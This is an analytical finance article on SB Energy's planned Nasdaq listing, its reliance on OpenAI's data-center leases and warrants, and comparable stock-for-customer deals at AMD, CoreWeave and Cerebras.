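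SB Energy warns that it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI as both an equity investor and a tenant, according to Kotak Neo's *SB Energy Files For US IPO, Eyes Nasdaq Listing*. The company also says it could suffer material harm if OpenAI's finances worsen. The capacity figures support the warning, which would prove little on its own because prospectuses list many remote risks. Because OpenAI has both roles, a crisis there could deprive SB Energy of rent and of a shareholder able to invest more money at the same time.

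SB Energy could reduce its dependence on OpenAI by leasing its other sites to different companies. Its 900-megawatt project in Scurry County, Texas, has no tenant, but even if another company leased the whole site, OpenAI would still account for about 90% of the contracted capacity. That share would fall much further only if SB Energy leased a second campus on the scale of its Ohio site to another company, or if OpenAI gave up part of the Ohio site.

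### What the contracts could be worth

Reports of the valuation SB Energy wanted range from $50 billion to $60 billion. The higher figure is more than 200 times the company's annual revenue, estimated from the first half of 2026. 金融界 points out that this ratio compares a price based on future data centers with revenue from existing solar farms, so it is a poor guide to whether the price is fair.

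A better test is to compare the rent with the cost of the buildings, with both converted to today's money. The next table uses the rent schedule above and spreads the $173 billion evenly from 2027 to 2032. It assumes OpenAI pays the running costs, as the tenant in Austin does.

| Interest rate | Rent in today's money | Construction in today's money | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $196 billion | $142 billion | $54 billion |
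| 8% | $157 billion | $133 billion | $24 billion |
| 10% | $127 billion | $126 billion | $1 billion |

SB Energy's $430 billion in contracts is worth about $54 billion to the company at a discount rate of 6%, and almost nothing at 10%. The rate matters so much because the company pays for the buildings early and collects the rent over more than 20 years.

The table leaves out the solar business, any campuses SB Energy may lease in future, and whatever the buildings are worth after the leases end. If the buildings were then worth half their cost, that would add about $13 billion, discounted at 8%. A buyer who pays $50 billion and requires an 8% return is therefore relying partly on leases that SB Energy hasn't signed.

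A blended rate of around 8% across debt and equity seems plausible, while 6% would need very cheap debt. The US government was paying about 5% on ten-year bonds in late October, after a peak of 5.34%, and SoftBank agreed in September to pay 9.75% on bonds lasting seven and a half years. Nvidia's guarantee should let SB Energy borrow at a lower rate than SoftBank's for the Ohio buildings it covers, but shareholders usually want a higher return than lenders because lenders get paid first.

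### Why the listing is late

SB Energy announced in May 2026 that it would file a confidential draft with the SEC. Filing confidentially lets a company answer the regulator's questions before the public sees its accounts. That month Newswav's *SoftBank hires banks for US IPOs of SB Energy* reported that SoftBank had hired five banks and that the listing could come as early as September. w.media reported that the shares would trade on Nasdaq under the symbol SBE and that small investors in Britain would have access through a platform run by Marex Financial.

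A company usually begins its roadshow, a series of meetings with potential investors, about two weeks after it publishes the prospectus. SB Energy instead held a call that month in which Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, and Sachin Katti, its head of infrastructure, discussed the Ohio campus's prospects. Some investors took the call as a sign that SB Energy knew about their doubts, according to 卜's summary of a New York Times report. The banks still could not find enough buyers in the price range that SB Energy and its advisers had set, and the company moved the listing to the middle or end of October.

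Bloomberg gave a less worrying account two days later. According to the Korean version in 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] SB에너지, IPO 착수...SEC 심사 마무리되면 로드쇼*, SB Energy was ready to start the roadshow as soon as the SEC finished its review. Both reports can be true, since a company can struggle to find buyers while it waits for its regulator, but a wait for the SEC would not explain what happened next.

On October 22 The Information reported that SB Energy was considering listing in December or the following year. The banks by then valued it at about $60 billion, and investors were resisting a price based entirely on future income. SB Energy's executives were watching the planned listing of Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, and thought a December listing was possible if Anthropic's shares did well.

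Other companies also delayed or withdrew their listings. Holtec, a nuclear company, shelved its listing indefinitely in September, citing mainly uncertainty about data center development. Firmus, an Australian cloud company, withdrew in October. Form Energy, which makes long-duration batteries, postponed its listing to 2027 because the market wouldn't support its valuation, as Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Scoop*. By October 22 the main index of US chip shares had fallen more than 26% from its June high, and bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, yielded nearly 16%. SB Energy's shares were hard to sell at a high price when investors could get that yield with less risk, and SB Energy was not yet collecting rent.

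Investors were still willing to put some money into AI. Goswami (2026), in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*, noted that SoftBank's junk bonds seemed to be attracting healthy demand in the same week that SB Energy put off its listing. Much of the money from those bonds was going to OpenAI. Investors were therefore willing to lend to SoftBank at 9.75% but not to pay $50 billion for its data center company, which suggests that SB Energy's price was as much of a problem as its business.

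Earlier listings gave SB Energy some reason for confidence. CoreWeave raised $1.5 billion when it listed in 2025, and its shares had more than doubled by September 2026. Fermi America, a Texas developer, filed for a listing in 2025 with no revenue and no customers. SB Energy has a working power business and a signed tenant, so it appeared further along than Fermi. But it sought far more money than CoreWeave had raised.

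SoftBank has a reason to wait for a better price, because SB Energy would have to sell 20% of itself to raise $6 billion at a $30 billion valuation, but only 12% at $50 billion. However, at the planned average spending of $29 billion a year, SB Energy's unrestricted cash would last less than two weeks. Spending will start well below that average, because work in Ohio had not begun, and project loans will pay for much of it. Still, the longer the listing takes, the more SB Energy must rely on lenders or on SoftBank.

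The amendment of November 19 suggests that SB Energy had not given up on listing. The SEC generally doesn't let a company list on accounts more than about four and a half months old, so the June figures would have been too old by mid-November. By adding accounts to the end of September, SB Energy could still list in December or early in 2027.

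## Does the money return to where it started?

Very little of the money has returned so far. SB Energy has not finished a building, so OpenAI has not paid it any rent. SB Energy must also buy software from OpenAI, but those purchases will return only about a tenth of OpenAI's $500 million. The deal's valuations are much more circular than its cash flows. OpenAI's promise to pay rent supports most of the price SB Energy wants for its shares, and OpenAI, SoftBank and Nvidia all gain if investors accept that price.

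### A ledger of the payments

The table lists the known payments between the four companies that relate to SB Energy's data centers, and SoftBank's and Nvidia's purchases of OpenAI shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported in April that Nvidia and SoftBank had each put in $30 billion. But SoftBank was still paying its $30 billion in October, so Nvidia may not have paid in full by April either.

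| Payer | Recipient | Payment | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | OpenAI | $64.6 billion for shares | cash | paid |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion for shares | cash | promised, at least partly paid |
| SoftBank | SB Energy | $1.5 billion of investment | cash | paid |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | $500 million for shares | cash | paid |
| Nvidia | SB Energy | $1.5 billion in advance for shares | cash | presumably paid |
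| Nvidia | SB Energy | $1.5 billion for shares at the listing price | cash | conditional on the listing |
| SB Energy | OpenAI | warrants worth $5.5 billion in June | shares | conditional on the listing and on SB Energy's market value |
| SB Energy | OpenAI | at least $50 million for software and services | cash | promised through 2028 |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | about $427 billion of rent | cash | conditional on finished buildings |
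| SoftBank | SB Energy | about $2.5 billion of rent in Austin | cash | conditional on a finished building |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of chips in half of the Ohio campus | cash | expected by Nvidia |
| Nvidia | SB Energy | up to $105 billion under the guarantee | cash | conditional on a default by OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | repayment of anything Nvidia pays under the guarantee | cash | conditional on the same default |

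The entries marked simply as "paid" total $66.6 billion. All of that money was investment, and 97% of it went to OpenAI. Most of the payments for goods and services are still to come, so any judgment about where the money ends up is partly a forecast.

### Does cash come back as sales?

The smallest loop runs from OpenAI to SB Energy and back. OpenAI invested $500 million in SB Energy, which must spend at least $50 million on OpenAI's products. This would have been a very expensive way to buy revenue, because OpenAI put in $10 for every $1 of guaranteed sales and also has to pay for the computing that those products use.

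The warrants could return far more than $50 million, but the cash would come from other investors, not SB Energy, because OpenAI would receive shares and have to sell them. At June's estimate, the proceeds would pay for two to three years of rent in Milam County, or a little over 1% of everything OpenAI owes SB Energy under its leases.

A larger loop starts with SoftBank, which funds OpenAI and controls the company that will collect OpenAI's rent. If the buildings open on schedule, OpenAI will pay about $13 billion of rent by the end of 2030, a fifth of what SoftBank has invested in it. Until then, OpenAI expects to spend far more than it earns, so some of that rent will in effect be investors' money. SoftBank and Nvidia together supplied about half of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round. Their share would be more than two-thirds if Amazon never paid the $35 billion that depends on OpenAI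 going public or reaching a technological milestone.

If OpenAI paid its early rent entirely out of that round, between $6 billion and $9 billion of the rent would have come from SoftBank or Nvidia. This is a high estimate, because OpenAI could also pay rent from customer revenue. The rent would not be a profit for SoftBank, because SB Energy has to spend several times as much on construction in the same years.

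Nvidia's loop is even larger. Its $30 billion investment equals 15% to 20% of what it expects OpenAI to spend on one generation of chips for half of the Ohio campus. The investment could help start those sales, but OpenAI would have to find the other 80% or more elsewhere.

### Does the deal inflate anyone's revenue?

The deal has hardly affected SB Energy's revenue yet. According to Zitron, the company's data center division brought in $653,000 in the first half of 2026, less than half of 1% of the company's revenue.

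OpenAI's accounts will barely change either. Its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to a Reuters headline cited in a letter from US Senator Warren to the company. SB Energy's purchases of about $17 million a year would increase that revenue by less than 0.1%. The SEC alleges that the comparable figure in the Near Intelligence case was 27%.

The warrants will actually reduce SB Energy's reported revenue, because the company will deduct their cost from OpenAI's rent.

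Once the rent starts, the main question will be whether it is higher than an unrelated tenant would pay. The Austin site gives one reason for suspicion, because SoftBank's affiliate is to pay $3.3 million per megawatt a year there, 37% more than the $2.4 million average implied for OpenAI's sites, although the buildings cost about the same per megawatt. The Austin lease is shorter, so the landlord has less time to recover its money. At 8% interest, recovering the cost in 15 years instead of 20 would justify about 15% more rent. A small site may also cost more to run or finance, but SoftBank could be overpaying its own subsidiary.

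Even if it is, the effect is small. Charging OpenAI's average rate in Austin would reduce SB Energy's rent by about $45 million a year, against more than $21 billion from all three campuses in 2033.

OpenAI's own rent is harder to judge, because the companies negotiated it together with the investment and the warrants. OpenAI may also gain some influence over its landlord. Zitron, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI can name a member of SB Energy's board as long as it owns 5% of the shares. It would probably own more than that if SB Energy listed at $50 billion and OpenAI exercised its first warrants. OpenAI could use the board seat to push for lower rent, but as a shareholder it also gains when SB Energy reports more revenue. Later leases between the two will therefore be weaker evidence of market rents than leases between unrelated companies.

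### Is one company's valuation evidence for another's?

The loop through valuations is far larger than the loop through software sales:

| | Amount | Multiple of the software purchases |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy's minimum purchases from OpenAI | $50 million | 1 |
| OpenAI's warrants, June 2026 | $5.5 billion | 110 |
| SoftBank's gain on paper from OpenAI | $45 billion | 900 |
| The valuation SB Energy reportedly wanted | $50 billion | 1,000 |

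The difference has two causes. First, a sale counts once, when a customer buys something, whereas a share price includes the profit that investors expect over decades. OpenAI's signature on a 20-year lease can therefore raise SB Energy's value long before OpenAI pays any rent. Second, the price of a few shares determines the reported value of all the others. If outsiders bought 12% of SB Energy for $6 billion, the remaining 88% would be worth $44 billion on paper, although nobody had paid that much for it.

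A high valuation is good evidence of a company's worth when the investors who set it have nothing to gain beyond the return on their shares. SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon promised $110 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's last round, or 90%, and all three stand to gain in other ways. SoftBank controls one of OpenAI's landlords, Nvidia sells the chips, and Zitron lists Amazon among the cloud companies that rent Nvidia's chips to OpenAI. If Nvidia paid $5 billion too much for its OpenAI shares but earned an extra $10 billion of profit on chips as a result, it would still gain $5 billion overall.

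The remaining $12 billion came from other investors at the same $852 billion valuation, which is a large sum to risk on a price they didn't believe. But it is weaker evidence for that valuation than the full $122 billion would have been if it had all come from outsiders.

SB Energy has even less independent support for its price. OpenAI is its tenant, SoftBank is its parent, and Nvidia agreed to a price that depends on the listing. Nvidia's $3 billion shows that it wants the campus built, but not that it thinks $50 billion is a fair price. Yet Nvidia would supply 30% to 38% of the new money if the public bought $5 billion to $7 billion of shares.

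SB Energy's valuation depends much more on OpenAI than OpenAI's does on SB Energy. OpenAI's investment and warrants in SB Energy were worth about $6 billion in June, or 0.7% of OpenAI's own valuation, so a fall in SB Energy's price would barely affect OpenAI directly. SB Energy's rent has a present value of about $157 billion at an 8% discount rate, only $24 billion more than its construction costs. If investors lost confidence in OpenAI and expected 10% less rent, that margin would shrink by two-thirds, to $8 billion. Nvidia's guarantee and the option to stop building would reduce the loss, but small changes in confidence in OpenAI would still greatly affect SB Energy's value.

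SoftBank could complete the circle by borrowing against SB Energy's shares after the listing and investing the money in OpenAI, but it can't do that yet. Although the four companies can raise each other's valuations to some extent, they need outside investors to accept the price before SB Energy can list at $50 billion, and those investors resisted it in September and October.

### From "interconnected" to "circular"

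In January 2026, three established outlets covered the deal without calling it circular. Bloomberg came closest, writing that interconnected deals were helping to "prop up the AI sector" and raising concerns about what would happen if demand fell short. LexisNexis' *OpenAI, SoftBank invest $1 billion in SB Energy as Stargate buildout expands*, a copy of a Reuters report, mentions that SB Energy would become OpenAI's customer but treats the deal mainly as part of a race for electricity. Only SiliconANGLE mentioned that this was the second time OpenAI had invested in an affiliate of one of its own investors. A month earlier, it had bought a stake in Thrive Holdings, a unit of Thrive Capital, which had invested more than $1 billion in OpenAI.

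The New York Times had already used "Circular Deals" in the headline of an October 2025 article about OpenAI that Warren also cites. The January reporters probably had too little information, since SB Energy had not yet disclosed the warrants.

By August, the label "circular" was common. Axios expected the Ohio lease to revive fears of a "circular" AI bubble that could threaten the wider financial system, and also reported Huang's denial. Fortune (2026) called the campus a test of whether the AI industry can bring in enough outside money to justify what it is spending on itself. At the end of the month, The Next Web described the arrangement as "circular by design" because each company's valuation depended partly on the others continuing to commit money. But it overstated SoftBank's position by saying that SoftBank owns two of the four companies, when SoftBank has only a minority stake in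 OpenAI.

The prospectus gave critics much better evidence in September, but several outlets were more worried about problems other than circularity. TechRepublic warned businesses that the price and availability of AI services increasingly depend on a few firms with financial ties to one another. For Latitude Media, the biggest question was whether SB Energy could complete the project at all, which would be a risk even if the company had no financial ties to its tenant. It also noted how carefully SB Energy had distanced itself from the gas plant that the Ohio campus depends on.

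### Zitron's "pure" case

In the harshest reading of the deal, published on September 4, Zitron argues that defenders of other AI deals can always point to an unknown number of outside customers. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to many companies besides OpenAI, so nobody can say exactly how much of its revenue is circular. That defense doesn't work for SB Energy's data centers, because OpenAI accounts for nearly all of their future rent. Zitron concludes that only circular financing makes the listing possible, because most of SB Energy's valuation comes from contracts for OpenAI to rent capacity it can't afford, in buildings that SB Energy can't afford to construct.

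Most of his figures are accurate:

| Zitron's figure | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has 99.4% of the data center capacity | 8,753 of 8,803 megawatts | correct |
| 97% of the backlog is more than four years away | $13 billion of $439 billion is due sooner | correct |
| SB Energy must spend $178 billion | $176 billion in November's filing | close |
| OpenAI accounts for all $439 billion of backlog | about $427 billion, after removing electricity and Austin | about 3% too high |
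| No data center capacity will open before 2028 | SB Energy expects rent from Austin in late 2026 | too broad, but plausible for OpenAI's sites |
| OpenAI needs more than ten times its current revenue to pay | rent of about $21 billion a year at full capacity | not supported by the rent alone |

His breakdown of the backlog comes from SB Energy's own estimates. The company expects $1 billion in the first two years, $12 billion in the next two, $30 billion in years five and six, $39 billion in years seven and eight, and the remaining $357 billion after that. So 81% of the backlog is more than eight years away.

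The claim that OpenAI needs ten times its revenue to pay SB Energy is the weakest. A full year's rent would roughly equal OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025. OpenAI must also buy chips for the buildings, which could cost another $60 billion to $80 billion a year by Nvidia's estimates. Rent and chips together would then come to four or five times its 2025 revenue, so OpenAI needs to grow a great deal, but not tenfold. Zitron may have compared the whole backlog with a single year of revenue, or included OpenAI's commitments to other companies.

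The deal is purely circular in SB Energy's data center customers, but not in its funding. OpenAI, SoftBank and Nvidia have paid or promised $5 billion for SB Energy's shares. Even if SB Energy spent all of that on data centers, it would cover only about 3% of their expected $173 billion cost. Nearly all the rest has to come from lenders, investors in the listing, or eventually rent.

### The case for the deal

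The money is paying for buildings in Milam County where OpenAI will be able to train and run its models, whether or not SB Energy's shares were overpriced. When two firms merely trade inflated invoices, neither ends up with a new asset.

Landlords also commonly give incentives to important tenants. A shopping center may charge a department store less rent because the store attracts customers for the smaller shops. OpenAI attracts lenders instead, so a discount of 7% to 10% on the Milam County rent seems reasonable, even if the timing of the warrants is unusual.

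Having to persuade lenders is probably the best protection against a deal that makes sense only on paper. The Next Web reports that US banks stepped back from a $16.3 billion financing package for an Oracle data center, and that the bond investor PIMCO had to take $10 billion of it. Lenders don't gain if a valuation rises, so they have little reason to accept a rent that the tenant can't pay.

In Ohio, however, a bank that lends against the guaranteed buildings may be judging Nvidia's credit more than OpenAI's business. Lenders also depend much less on SB Energy's success than shareholders do, because rent that covers a building's loan payments is enough to repay the bank but not to make SB Energy worth $50 billion.

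Anyone who buys SB Energy's shares is counting on OpenAI to at least survive, because OpenAI's failure would put more than 99% of SB Energy's data center capacity at risk. Samuel Kerr, head of equity capital markets at the financial news service Mergermarket, argued for the shares on the grounds that SB Energy lets investors benefit from the growth of AI "without having to try and pick AI winners and losers", according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. That is often true of landlords. If ten AI companies each rented a tenth of a landlord's space, the failure of one would put only a tenth of the rent at risk.

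Kerr's view is more convincing if the buildings are easy to rent again. According to the same report, S&P Global Ratings expects the largest cloud companies' investment in AI infrastructure to exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027, so another tenant might well want a finished campus. The amount Nvidia guarantees is based on what the buildings cost, so it mainly protects SB Energy's lenders. Shareholders who paid for 20 years of profit from OpenAI's rent could still lose most of their money.

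SB Energy makes a similar argument in its prospectus, citing a finding that 92% of companies plan to spend more on AI over the next three years. The finding supports the idea of growth across the industry, but those companies could spend the money with OpenAI's competitors.

### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's accounts once it starts paying rent on a large scale, probably in 2029 or 2030. Suppose it then receives $50 billion a year from customers, spends $45 billion on everything except rent, and owes SB Energy $10 billion in rent. Customers would cover half of the rent and investors the other half. If SoftBank supplied half of the investors' share, $2.5 billion of its money would return to its subsidiary as rent. If customers paid OpenAI $60 billion instead, they would cover all of the rent, and SoftBank's investments in OpenAI and SB Energy would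 both have worked.

OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders can't yet make that calculation. It would have to disclose much more if it listed its shares. For now, outsiders can use the timing of its fundraising as a rough guide. If OpenAI repeatedly had to raise money from SoftBank or Nvidia shortly before large rent payments were due, the charge that the financing is circular would be much stronger.

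SB Energy could provide some evidence sooner by leasing its planned Scurry County site to a company with no stake in SB Energy and no warrants. If that tenant agreed to pay around $2.4 million per megawatt a year, OpenAI's rent would look like a market price. A much lower rent would suggest that the investment and the warrants had helped raise OpenAI's rent, and that SB Energy's backlog overstates what its buildings could earn from other tenants.

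## Which other AI suppliers gave their customers stock?

The chipmakers AMD and Cerebras and the cloud company CoreWeave gave OpenAI shares, or the right to buy them for almost nothing, when OpenAI agreed to become a major customer. AMD's warrants look most like SB Energy's and have the same price of one cent a share. But OpenAI can't use them until it has bought AMD's chips, whereas SB Energy's warrants depend on the company's listing and market value.

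### AMD's warrants

AMD competes with Nvidia in AI chips. On October 5, 2025, it issued OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares, and OpenAI agreed the same day to buy AMD's Instinct chips. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), its notice to the SEC, sets several conditions:

1. OpenAI, or companies buying for it, must purchase chips. The first shares vest after AMD delivers one gigawatt of chips, and the last only after purchases reach six gigawatts.
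2. AMD's share price must reach targets that rise to $600 for the final portion.
3. OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the shares that have vested.
4. OpenAI must do all this by October 5, 2030, when any remaining rights lapse.

AMD removed the detailed vesting schedule from the published contract, so outsiders don't know how many shares each gigawatt earns.

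OpenAI committed to only the first gigawatt, so AMD needed a way to keep it buying. The contract describes the warrant as a "material inducement" to sign and an incentive to make substantial purchases. In its announcement, OpenAI said more vaguely that the warrant was meant to "align strategic interests". The companies agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes.

It could be a very large discount. RTÉ reported that AMD had 1.62 billion shares and a market value of $267 billion just before the announcement, which works out to about $165 a share. According to VectorShift's summary of AMD's next earnings call, the deal could bring AMD well over $100 billion in revenue.

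| AMD's share price | Value of 160 million shares | Compared with a $100 billion order |
|---|---|---|
| $165, before the announcement | $26 billion | 26% |
| $484, on November 3, 2026 | $77 billion | 77% |
| $600, the final target | $96 billion | 96% |

If AMD's shares stayed at $600 and OpenAI earned all of its warrants, OpenAI would get back nearly everything it had paid for the chips. AMD would keep the cash, and its other shareholders would bear the cost through dilution. They would probably accept that, since their shares would be worth more than three times as much as before the deal. The percentages are somewhat too high, because AMD expected more than $100 billion.

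The warrant can also help OpenAI pay for chips. OpenAI may sell the shares once it has them, and AMD agreed to register them for sale if necessary. OpenAI could then spend the cash from stock market investors on more of AMD's products. The higher AMD's share price, the more chips each portion of the warrant would pay for.

### What OpenAI had earned by late 2026

OpenAI had not earned any AMD shares by September 26, 2026, according to the quarterly filing cited in International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reports that AMD's share price has been above the final target, but no shares are released until the chips arrive.

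AMD began volume shipments of the MI455X, the chip for the first gigawatt, between July and September. OpenAI was among the customers already running the chip in AMD's new Helios racks, according to the earnings call transcript in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

To earn the whole warrant, OpenAI must buy about 1.5 gigawatts a year until October 2030. A new contract with TensorWave, a cloud company, may help. TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity for six years (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026). That is about 8% of six gigawatts. *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) notes that TensorWave runs only 35 megawatts today, that the first new capacity is due in 2027, and that the companies haven't disclosed whether the contract counts towards the six gigawatts. The warrant does allow purchases through approved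 third parties.

Nvidia's exclusivity in Ohio makes the target harder to reach, so OpenAI's two chip suppliers are in effect paying it to do opposite things.

The warrants first affected AMD's profit in the third quarter of 2026, when it recorded a $1.1 billion non-cash charge. The charge also covers warrants for Meta. AMD revalues both sets every quarter (Colliander, 2026, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*). SB Energy does the same, and its loss on OpenAI's warrants in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times its revenue, while AMD's charge was about 8% of its quarterly revenue.

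AMD excludes the charge from its adjusted profit, which was $2.09 a share, compared with $1.46 under standard accounting rules. The adjusted figure is a better guide to cash, but it counts the chip sales and leaves out part of what AMD gave up to win them.

### How investors and analysts reacted to AMD's deal

AMD's shares soared when it announced the OpenAI deal, Colliander writes. If OpenAI earned the full warrant, it would own about 9% of AMD, so AMD's value would have to rise by about 10% for existing shareholders to break even.

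In February 2026 AMD gave Meta a similar warrant, also for 160 million shares, with the same six-gigawatt and $600 final share price targets, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of AMD's filing. If both customers earned all their shares, they would together own about 16% of AMD. Marvell, another chip company, has given Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares, Colliander reports.

Meta's warrant makes it less likely that AMD designed the scheme mainly to help a customer short of money. Meta earns large profits from advertising and can pay for chips without a supplier's help. AMD was probably trying to win business from Nvidia, which had a much larger market share.

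Critics quoted by Colliander see the warrants as a sign of how circular the AI boom has become. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research told Reuters that the incentives contributed to some of the sales, but pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. Microsoft is also installing Helios racks, apparently without a warrant, which supports O'Donnell's view. Still, a customer that can earn back a quarter or more of the price in shares will buy more than it would at full price. AMD's sales to OpenAI and Meta are therefore weaker evidence of demand than its sales to other customers.

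### CoreWeave's shares for OpenAI

CoreWeave made OpenAI a simpler and much smaller stock offer seven months before AMD did. In March 2025, it signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion to supply OpenAI with computing capacity. CoreWeave (2025) announced that OpenAI would become an investor "through the issuance of $350.0 million of CoreWeave stock".

That wording doesn't make clear whether OpenAI paid for the stock. According to a summary on CoreWeave's website, OpenAI invested $350 million, which suggests that it paid. But BusinessWorld's *CoreWeave inks $11.9 billion contract with OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2025) reported that CoreWeave would receive no proceeds from the shares. The second account is more likely, because CoreWeave issued the shares under its service agreement with OpenAI, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave prices downsized IPO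 at $40* (2025). If OpenAI paid nothing, the stock amounted to a discount of about 3% on the five-year contract.

OpenAI got the shares when CoreWeave listed later that month. CoreWeave had promised a fixed dollar amount, so the number of shares depended on the listing price:

- At $51, the middle of the range CoreWeave had proposed, $350 million would have bought 6.9 million shares.
- At $40, the actual price, it bought 8.75 million.

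OpenAI therefore had no reason to want a high listing price, because a low one gave it more shares for the same $350 million and more to gain if the price later rose. Its SB Energy warrants are fixed in number, so every increase in the listing price makes them worth more.

Even with the contract, CoreWeave had to price its shares below its target range and sell 11.5 million fewer than planned. The share price later recovered, and if OpenAI kept its stake, it was worth more than $700 million by September 2026.

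### Cerebras's warrants and OpenAI's loan

Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate, designed to run AI models quickly. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a deal worth more than $20 billion in which OpenAI will use 750 megawatts of Cerebras' computing capacity.

Cerebras also disclosed warrants and a loan, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from an earlier version of the filing. OpenAI can earn up to 33.4 million shares if it buys two gigawatts of capacity by 2030, which would require using its option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts. According to Trendflows, OpenAI would pay $0.00001 a share, so it could buy all of them for about $334.

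OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion in January 2026, the reverse of vendor financing because the customer is funding the seller. The loan carries 6% interest and pays for data center infrastructure, according to Claw Times. OpenAI also funded SB Energy, but by buying shares. Lending is safer because Cerebras owes the $1 billion and the interest whatever happens to its share price.

Cerebras went public on May 14, 2026, at $185 a share, according to Bloomberg Government's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026). At that price, the shares OpenAI could earn were worth $6.2 billion, or 31% of the $20 billion contract. But OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys two gigawatts, which would cost about $53 billion at the same price per megawatt. The shares would amount to a discount of about 12% on that larger order.

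OpenAI could end up with roughly 14% of Cerebras, a larger stake than AMD offered. The shares carry no votes, but each can convert into an ordinary voting share. Even if OpenAI converted them all, it would have little formal control over Cerebras, because holders of another class of shares had 99.2% of the votes after the listing.

Investors were much keener on Cerebras than on CoreWeave or SB Energy. All three companies approached the stock market with a large contract from OpenAI, and all three had promised OpenAI stock. CoreWeave had to accept less than it wanted. Cerebras got more than the $150 to $160 a share it still expected three days before its listing. SB Energy had not listed by late November. The state of the market explains some of the difference, but Cerebras had also been delivering systems since 2020, while SB Energy had yet to open a data center.

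### How SB Energy's terms compare

| | AMD | CoreWeave | Cerebras | SB Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock for OpenAI | 160 million shares at $0.01 | $350 million of shares, apparently free | 33.4 million shares at $0.00001 | 3.99 million shares at $0.01 |
| Value | $26 billion before the announcement | $350 million at listing | $6.2 billion at listing | $3.6 billion at issue |
| OpenAI's order | over $100 billion, for 6 gigawatts | up to $11.9 billion | about $53 billion, for 2 gigawatts | perhaps $37 billion to $50 billion of rent in Milam County |
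| Stock compared with the order | up to 26% | 3% | 12% | 7% to 10% |
| What releases the stock | purchases and share price | the listing | purchases | the listing and market value |
| Issuer listed at signing? | yes | no | no | no |
| Shared major owner? | none reported | none reported | none reported | SoftBank |

The AMD and Cerebras figures include every share OpenAI could earn, so they overstate what those suppliers expected to give away. SB Energy's $3.6 billion estimate presumably allows for the chance that some warrants never vest.

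SB Energy's warrants are not unusually large by these standards. This comparison matters because SoftBank controls SB Energy and owns about 13% of OpenAI, which could have made it too generous to OpenAI. Suppose SoftBank owns 60% of SB Energy. For every $100 of value that SB Energy gives OpenAI, SoftBank loses $60 through its stake in SB Energy and gains $13 through its stake in OpenAI. Its net loss of $47 gives it a reason to bargain, though a weaker one than an owner with no stake in OpenAI would have. AMD has no parent with a stake in OpenAI, yet it offered OpenAI warrants worth a larger share of the order.

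The two unlisted suppliers without a shared owner gave very different amounts, so they don't provide a standard rate for judging SB Energy. CoreWeave's 3% may have been low because it already had a working cloud business and OpenAI needed capacity quickly. By contrast, SB Energy needed OpenAI's lease before it could finance the building.

AMD's public listing also let investors judge its deal sooner. AMD disclosed its warrants the day after signing, and investors could calculate their value from that day's share price. SB Energy's warrants remained undisclosed for almost eight months, and outsiders still have only the company's own estimate of their value.

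### Purchases or market value?

A customer earns stock by buying if the award is tied to purchases. If it is tied to market value, the customer is rewarded when investors become more optimistic for any reason. The next table shows what a customer would receive under three designs.

| What happens | Tied to purchases | Tied to market value | Tied to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer buys and the supplier's value rises | shares | shares | shares |
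| The customer buys but the value stays low | shares, though worth less | nothing | nothing |
| The customer doesn't buy but the value rises | nothing | shares | nothing |
| The customer doesn't buy and the value stays low | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Cerebras used the first design, at least in the terms reported so far. It gives customers shares only in return for business. A customer that keeps buying can count on receiving them, although their value varies with the share price.

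This design can encourage a customer to buy too much. The warrant AMD gave OpenAI carries the same risk whenever AMD's share price is above the targets. Suppose AMD released the shares in six equal portions, one for each gigawatt. At November's price of $484, each portion would be worth $12.9 billion, while a gigawatt of chips would cost about $17 billion. OpenAI could buy another gigawatt for a net cost of about $4 billion. At that price it might order chips it had little use for, and AMD would report the full sale before deducting any cost for the warrants.

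SB Energy's later warrants are closer to the second design. They can reward OpenAI for a general rise in AI shares unrelated to its lease, or leave it with nothing when the market falls, even if it pays all its rent. They also give OpenAI a reason to help SB Energy impress investors, for example by speaking on its investor calls, as OpenAI's finance chief did in September.

AMD's deal protects existing shareholders best because it combines both tests. Their stakes are diluted only after AMD has sold the chips and its share price has reached the target. OpenAI takes more risk, since it could buy all six gigawatts and still miss the last portion of the stock if AMD's share price is too low.

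SB Energy had one good reason to hand over its shares at the start, unlike AMD. OpenAI had already signed a long lease for the whole Milam County site, so SB Energy didn't need to keep persuading it to buy more. AMD did, because OpenAI had committed to only one gigawatt out of six. CoreWeave was in a similar position to SB Energy and also handed over its shares at the start.

But a signed lease is only a promise to pay. If AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI broke it, AMD can cancel any shares OpenAI hasn't yet earned. SB Energy has no comparable protection once OpenAI has exercised its first batch of warrants. SB Energy could have released the warrants gradually as buildings opened and OpenAI paid for them, which would have made the warrants much more like the rent discount described in its accounts.

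## Which other AI suppliers financed their own customers?

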